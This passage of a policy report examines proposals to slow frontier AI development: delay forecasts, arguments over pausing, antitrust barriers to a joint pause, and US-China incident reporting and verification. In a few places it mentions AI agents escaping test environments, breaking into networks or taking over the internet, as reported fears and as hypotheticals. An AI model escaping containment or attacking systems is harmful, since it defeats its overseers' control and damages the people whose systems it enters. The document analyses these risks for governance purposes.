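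A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations of models, they lose 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the total loss would be 28 days.

The AI Futures Project's model gives results of a similar size. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The table also includes an estimate for Dean and Larsen's proposed limit on research compute, this time with a 15% cap from January 2027.

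| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
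| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Very rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

Lifland's estimates for the waits assume that developers keep them up throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic waits, a rival could reach each milestone first.

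Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other. The AI Futures Project has also made mistakes before. Responding to a critique of its *AI 2027* timelines model, it acknowledged that its main correction would have moved the median date of one milestone by about nine months. Some such errors cancel out when forecasters compare two runs of the same model, but an error about how much progress depends on large training runs would not, and it could make the estimate of two to three days much too low.

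Amodei had called the six-week delay "very substantial" the day before Lifland's post, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing the setback to Anthropic. If the company is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. A company that delays alone can therefore lose much of its lead while doing little to postpone the danger, which is a strong argument for delaying together.

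These estimates also don't account for how a company uses the time. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such fixes could make a model harder to steal even if it arrived on schedule, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

### Arguments for slowing down

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

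Others accept much of this argument but want to go further. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

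Critics also argue that Amodei's proposals fall short of his own goal. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would add about four months, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour instead of stopping. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

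Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead rivals to adopt safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic, by staying at the frontier, also encourages them to race.

### Arguments against slowing down

The most common objection is that careful companies would let careless ones take the lead. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pledge, writing in its policy that if one developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't apply to a verifiable joint pause that includes the careless companies.

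The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even a joint pause would fail. Governments would not trust each other enough to stop or to open their computing systems to inspection, and nobody could force a powerful country to comply. The group thinks better verification would not solve this, because the hard part is getting rivals to commit. It adds that a successful pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The group also doubts that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system, so it sees less danger to justify that surveillance and control.

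*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This answers the fear of losing the lead only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

Delay also keeps benefits from people who need them soon. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI medicine could save 10 million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean 10 million deaths it could have prevented. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Much of the disagreement is about whether a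 delay would reduce the risk by even that much.

A slowdown could also concentrate power. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Jeremy Howard argued against slowing AI's self-improvement. But he said that if companies do want to slow it, the company with the best model should stop using that model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. The leader would then lose its advantage instead of protecting it. Howard claims that the frontier would not advance under this rule, but a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one.

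### Evidence that could change minds

Amodei and Lifland each say in general terms what would change their position. The arguments for the other two views in the table imply what evidence would count against them.

| View | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced AI safely if they slow down somewhat (Amodei) | Serious misbehaviour persists in new models despite the extra time and safety work |
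| The world needs a pause and many years of slowdown (Lifland) | Researchers find a way to build superintelligent AI safely and can justify high confidence in it |
| A joint pause cannot hold (Internet Governance Project) | Rival companies and governments accept inspections and keep to a trial pause |
| Voluntary steps are too small to matter (Häggström) | Capabilities grow measurably more slowly at every frontier developer, including in unreleased models |

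If competition law allows it, developers could gather some of this evidence through a two-week joint pause on one kind of work, such as high-risk reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some of this training on their own, so they should be able to manage a short trial. Inspectors could measure how quickly each company stopped and check whether any of the work continued under another name. The companies could also let a few staff run harmless jobs that break the pause's rules, without telling the inspectors, to see how many the inspectors found.

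## Keeping cooperation within competition law

A two-week joint pause would be an agreement between competitors to stop improving some of their products. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is meant to prevent such agreements, because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing. It can also limit milder forms of cooperation, so companies need legal advice before negotiating.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

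Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, it would ban most business contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, most famously price-fixing, are illegal per se. Once someone proves that such an agreement exists, the court won't consider the reasons for it.

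An agreement to limit output, meaning what companies produce or when they offer it, is usually illegal per se too. Suppose three companies each charge $20 a month for an AI model and plan to release a better one in March. If they agree to wait until September, none of them loses customers to the others, and subscribers spend six months paying the same price for a worse product. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that courts ordinarily condemn such limits "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court wrote this in a 1984 case about televised college football, but it applied the rule of reason there because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between teams. AI developers would find it hard to use that exception, since they can build models without agreements between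 them.

Customers as well as governments can sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. If the three companies had 10 million subscribers in total, and the delay made each subscription worth 10% less for six months, customers would lose $120 million and could receive $360 million in damages. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

A company can break section 1 only by making an agreement. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are probably legal under it, because each company appears to have decided alone.

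Competition law can complicate even cooperation with the government. A US executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to offer 90 days if no rival used the extra 60 to get ahead. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from coordinating this, because they would be agreeing to delay their products.

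### From publishing to a formal pause

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety findings | Lowest | A company can publish without agreeing anything with its rivals |
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Each company still decides for itself what to build and sell |
| Joint testing | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Tests of unreleased models show rivals what is coming and when |
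| Common standards | Moderate | Members can write a standard that shuts out a competitor |
| Shared auditor that triggers pauses | High | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| Formal pause | Highest | Competitors promise each other to limit output |

The last two places follow Felstead's assessment of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. The order of the first four is less certain and depends on the details. For example, an exchange about jailbreaks would become much riskier if the participants also discussed prices or launch dates. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use shared information reduce this risk.

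According to Just Security, some sharing of safety information is presumably legal already, but the law isn't clear enough for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact a rival's researchers directly. A legal review can take so long that busy researchers don't bother to ask for one. The problem is worse for start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) gives fear of regulators as one possible explanation. The International Center for Law & Economics has since cited the same exercise to argue that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by leading companies to narrow projects or never start them. But the companies also had a commercial reason to hide their unreleased models from each other, so the exercise is weak evidence that the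 law was the obstacle.

Standards are riskier than tests because companies can misuse them against a competitor. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. The steel makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. An AI standards body can lower this risk by giving smaller developers a vote and publishing the evidence for each requirement.

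Developers that share an auditor each sign a contract with the auditor alone, which Felstead considers easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But if the contracts require developer B to stop work when developer A's model fails a test, together they limit competition between A and B. The arrangement described earlier, in which a custodian brings signed commitments into force on the same day, has the same weakness because each company signs in return for the others' signatures.

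### A workable pause creates evidence

Felstead points out that companies need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, verification and penalties for cheating to make a pause hold, but that a customer who sued could use all of these to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. The signed commitment would show that they agreed, and the inspection reports would show that each company stopped work as promised. A penalty clause would make it hard to argue that they had happened to pause at the same time by coincidence.

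Companies could avoid creating this evidence by relying on a vague understanding, but then nobody could verify it. A secret agreement would be just as illegal as a public one and would look worse if it came out.

Precise terms can also help the companies. Under the rule of reason, they could point to a narrow trigger, a short duration and an independent auditor as evidence that the pause went no further than the danger required. But if the court decided that the pause was illegal per se, it would not consider that evidence.

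### Safety as a defence

Askell and colleagues argue that competition can push AI developers to cut safety work. An American engineers' society made a similar argument about its own profession in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics banned members from bidding against each other on price, which the society said would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public.

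The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally serves the public, and a profession couldn't escape the law by arguing that competition was bad for its own field. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products and services would amount to repealing the Act.

Felstead suggests that judges might treat AI more leniently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI from engineering very well, since people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The possible scale of the harm is a better distinction, and so is the form of the restriction. The engineers banned price bidding on every project, however simple, whereas a pause like Alaga and Schuett's would cover only models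 that fail a safety test and similar models.

Some specialists don't want courts or agencies to make this exception. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert argues that agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition and that the 1978 ruling may forbid it. The expert also fears that officials would then weigh competition against other social and economic goals.

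A company's lawyers have to give advice before any court settles the question. Even if they think the company would eventually win, they may advise against a pause that could lead to years of litigation.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs are AI users from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeks triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

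According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The alleged proposal was Amodei's essay of 12 September. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

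Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, companies will have a reason to stop discussing their legal doubts in public, even though regulators need to hear those doubts to resolve them.

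The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If the court finds an agreement that is illegal per se, the companies' sincerity won't help them.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs in such cases must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, because similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Lehane's statement is probably their best evidence, since it confirms that three of the companies were talking. But Lehane described work on safety, and the plaintiffs need to connect that work to a promise to slow down. Their case against SpaceXAI looks weaker because the company wasn't one of the three. They also have to show that subscribers lost something.

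No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If the court dismissed the case for lack of an agreement, developers would still know little about whether a formal pause is legal. But a ruling that public statements like these could amount to an agreement would make even the safest form of cooperation riskier.

### Five possible remedies

Companies could reduce the legal risk of a joint pause in several ways, but none that exists today would protect them fully.

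| Remedy | Could it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect companies from customers' lawsuits? | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if the Department of Justice is willing | No | Yes, but it often takes months |
| New agency guidance | It could explain when the rule of reason applies | No | Not yet |
| Statute on joint research | No, it excludes limits on output | Partly, by limiting damages to actual losses | Yes |
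| Narrow waiver | Yes | Yes, if they can prove their purpose | No |
| Legal duty to pause | Yes | Largely | No |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice, which tells them how it would apply antitrust law to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. Several experts on the Chamber's panel favour this route, although one wants the agencies to reply faster. The process suits a standing arrangement, such as a shared auditor, much better than an urgent response to a newly discovered jailbreak.

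General guidance would help companies that can't wait for a letter. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to ProMarket, they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that they were still working on them in July. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the free-market group CEI all asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. Guidance is the least controversial remedy because groups with different politics support it.

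But guidance doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. For cybersecurity, Congress added legal protection 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance. If the agencies issued AI guidance in December 2026 and Congress took equally long, companies would get similar protection in August 2028.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and a company that loses pays for the actual harm, not triple that amount. The Act could cover joint safety tests but not a joint pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary limits on output in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability. Just Security objects that the Act's notification process usually doesn't suit fast, informal work between researchers.

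Amodei wants a narrow waiver, and in July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bipartisan bill that would create one. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about listed dangers, including help with weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay development or release to reduce such a danger if they first notify the Department of Justice of the danger and the scope of the delay.

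Suppose A and B want to pause because A's model keeps escaping from its test environment. They could start as soon as they sent the notice, because the bill doesn't require approval. If a customer sued, A and B would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the pause served another purpose. That could be difficult, since a pause also temporarily spares the companies from competing with each other. The government could still ask a court to stop the pause if it seemed likely to increase the danger overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

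The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to information sharing. An agreement to delay would have to pass the test of purpose, but a time limit and a clear ban on discussing prices would make abuse easier to spot.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office argues that companies need the bill because the protection for sharing information about cyber threats has no equivalent for AI. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that existing cybersecurity law already covers some AI research, but would still prefer an explicit rule. The Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the bill, also supports it.

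Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption had become law when the subscribers sued in September.

Most experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption because they feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear limits.

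The strongest protection would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop under specified conditions, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that developers had shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe by themselves.

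Encouragement from officials isn't a defense under competition law, though a legal duty can be. In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend their coordinated buying by arguing that federal employees had known about it and tacitly approved it. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 therefore wouldn't protect them if they later agreed to limit output.

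### Whether companies exaggerate the risk

Some critics think AI companies are using antitrust law as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Ferguson worries that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later attributed a similar view to the administration.

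Ferguson's objection isn't to all forms of legal clarity. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

Miller makes a milder version of the criticism in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The companies' conduct supports this, since Forum members exchange jailbreaks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held weeks of talks without a waiver.

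Fear of antitrust law is a much more convincing explanation for the lack of a joint pause than for silence about a dangerous flaw. A pause closely resembles the kind of agreement that courts condemn, and customers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. The evidence that the law also prevents ordinary sharing of safety information comes largely from companies, their industry body and people who want the law changed. Just Security, which considers antitrust fears a central obstacle, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

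One test of a company's sincerity is whether it brings regulators a specific plan. In September, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before they could judge them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A company that wants to cooperate could submit a draft plan that names the danger, the work it would stop and the conditions for resuming it.

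The terms of a pause can also show whether it mainly protects the companies. Regulators should be suspicious if a pause covers models that passed their safety tests, has no conditions for ending, or stops newcomers from catching up but doesn't make them safer. They should also investigate if the companies raise prices during the pause or discuss customers at safety meetings.

### The European rule

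A US waiver would not protect companies from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Joint safety research could meet these conditions more easily than a pause, especially if each company contributes different skills.

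In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case differs from an agreement among AI developers to limit a technology that may cause harm, because the carmakers limited one that reduces it. But it shows that the Commission will punish companies for holding back technical progress together, even if they don't fix prices.

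## Extending verification and incident reporting to China

Even if US and EU competition authorities approved a joint pause, it would not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer. Including them would require an agreement between governments, because a Chinese company could hardly admit American inspectors without its government's permission, and either government might run its own AI programme.

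### When the parties are rival states

Companies can ask a court to enforce the penalties in a contract, but no court can force the US or China to pay a fine. If one cheated, the other could only leave the agreement or retaliate, for example by restricting trade. Rival states therefore need either an equally convincing threat or a better chance of detecting cheating.

Inspection is also riskier between states. An inspector learns where a data centre is, how guards protect it and perhaps how the developer trains its models, all of which would help a spy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose too much.

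Suppose each site visit has a 5% chance of revealing a breach, and neither government will accept more than ten visits a quarter. Three visits a quarter give a 14% chance of detecting a breach, which is enough at d = 0.9. At d = 0.6, inspectors would need 22 visits, so the governments couldn't agree on a scheme that works. Checks that reveal very little, such as comparing hashes, are therefore more valuable between states than between companies.

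Governments can also hide work in ways that companies can't. They can put chips on a military base, order suppliers to falsify records and imprison whistleblowers. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But governments have spies and satellites to look for each other's hidden programmes.

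American sales records will become less useful if China makes more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A chip register would need Chinese manufacturers to take part.

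### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials met in New York before Xi's September visit to Washington and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings. This was the first AI dialogue within the countries' trade talks, and China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue, according to 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. However, officials from the two countries had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024.

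Both governments published the result on 25 and 26 September. The table compares the American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
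| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. The difference may not matter, because Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. But in a dispute, one side could claim that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent wasn't an "SI incident".

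Neither text defines an incident, names the office that would answer an alert, or sets a deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not explained what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

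### What a useful alert would contain

If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, the company would see an attack from Chinese servers and might suspect China's army. A useful alert would list the systems the agent entered, include technical traces that the company could match with its own records, and confirm whether the developer had stopped the agent.

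A government should ideally send the alert before the victim complains. A later alert would be little evidence that the attack was unintended, because a government caught hacking could blame a runaway agent. But a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so a hotline between capitals would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach.

Nuclear agreements offer models for the missing terms. In 1971, the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation, a much clearer trigger than "AI incident". They later opened centres staffed around the clock. A telephone line alone isn't enough because either side can decline a call, as China's defence minister did when the American defence secretary tried to reach him after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

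玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has raised some of the same questions. It said the November talks should settle which events count as serious, how soon each side must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could start cooperating before Washington does. California could exchange safety standards with Chinese bodies, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

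Open-weight models create another gap in reporting. Bessent described the channel as a way to report incidents involving each country's own models, but if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it for an attack, both the developer and Beijing may be unaware of it.

### The November meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Both governments had also promised a separate exchange between officials, but they still hadn't announced a date for it two days before the leaders met, and it is unclear whether it took place.

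Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the same interview, he described the rule as covering only a "major military operation", which would leave out many smaller uses of force. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

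A promise to keep people involved is also very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell by examining a weapon whether an officer considered its recommendation or approved it without thought. Neither BigGo Finance nor AsiaOne reported that the incident channel had opened.

### China's position and its developers' commitments

China presents itself as the side that wants more cooperation. Before the US-China summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to an AI supply chain agreement between the US and nine other countries by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

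Opposing exclusive groups also serves China's interests, because it is partly a way to object to American limits on chip sales, which the US tightened three days before the leaders met. Whether China accepts inspections of its own developers would be a better test of its intentions.

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, but none of the 12 safety frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about safety. These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 and have the same weakness, because they set no capability threshold at which a company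 must stop.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The framework shows that Chinese researchers use concepts similar to those used elsewhere, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Chinese developers are easier to check in one respect, because many release their models' weights and outsiders such as METR can test those models without the developer's permission.

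### Lessons from nuclear testing

In 1974, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't take effect until 1990, partly because American officials doubted that they could verify it. They used earthquake sensors to estimate the size of Soviet explosions. In a common formula, an explosion's magnitude is 0.75 × log₁₀ of its yield in kilotons, plus a constant that depends on the local rock. An explosion at the main Soviet site registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada, where hotter rock absorbed more of the waves. Anyone who used Nevada's constant for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and so would mistake a legal 100-kiloton test for a 290-kiloton violation.

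The two countries addressed such doubts with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each let the other's scientists bury a cable near one of its nuclear devices. The explosion crushed the cable, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. Both sides could then compare this figure with readings from distant sensors. In 1990 they agreed on detailed inspection rules, and the treaty came into force that December.

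AI verifiers could make a similar mistake by assuming that Chinese chips are as efficient as Nvidia's. If a Chinese chip did half as many operations per unit of electricity, the verifiers would estimate twice the true amount of computation and might accuse an honest developer of cheating. In an AI version of the experiment, each country could train an open-weight model in one of its own data centres while inspectors from the other country measured power and network traffic and recomputed part of the run. The host would secretly add jobs on some days. Afterwards, both sides would learn how many of these jobs the inspectors had caught, and neither would have to expose a secret model.

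Scientists can start work on verification before their governments agree to it. In 1976, an international group of experts began designing a worldwide network to monitor nuclear tests, two decades before countries signed the treaty banning all such tests. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site.

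The comparison has limits. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but secret training can look like ordinary commercial computing. A limit on training compute also becomes less meaningful over time, unlike the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. AI inspectors might bring home a training method that helps their own country catch up, whereas nuclear inspectors were checking a technology their country already had. Diplomats had 16 years to make the 1974 treaty work, but Amodei expects a major danger within 6 to 12 months.

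### Which safety research rivals can share

Some safety research would help a rival's military. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation, and are more cautious about the other two areas in the table. The paper doesn't score the areas numerically, and the examples illustrate its reasoning.

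| Area | Suitability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Good | They check promises without making models more capable, though a rival might plant a hidden flaw in a shared device |
| Protocols, such as steps for handling an incident | Good | The two sides can agree on procedures without revealing how their models work |
| Shared infrastructure | Riskier | Common software or hardware could give a rival a way into other systems |
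| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Riskier | Tests can reveal how capable a model is and what an attacker should try |

Verification methods also suit joint work because neither side is likely to trust a device that the other built alone. The incident channel is a protocol, so it is also among the safer areas for cooperation. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models falls between protocols and evaluations. The two countries could agree to test every model before internal use and keep the results for a fixed period, without exchanging their test questions about biological weapons.

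### Whether to cooperate now

Some people want verification before any agreement that limits AI development. This is Anthropic's condition for a joint pause. The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for this view, but waiting for a proven system could mean years without any limits.

Others would begin with modest steps. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to talk regularly before an emergency occurs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow them. Incident alerts need less verification than a pause in AI development, because a country that receives a false alert can investigate it without giving up any of its own work. But regular meetings can also let both governments appear responsible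 while avoiding harder commitments.

A third group thinks that limits agreed with China would be unwise or impossible to verify. Trump dismissed warnings about existential danger as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the US. The Internet Governance Project doubts that either government would open its computing systems to the other. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These are serious objections to a joint pause, because a hidden Chinese programme could overtake American companies that had stopped, but they are weaker against an incident channel. A technological lead doesn't prevent an American agent from escaping into a Chinese network, and Bessent supports the channel.

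The governments could test the channel cheaply by sending each other unannounced practice alerts, including at night and on public holidays. They would record how long someone with the authority to act took to reply, and whether the warning reached the company that needed it.
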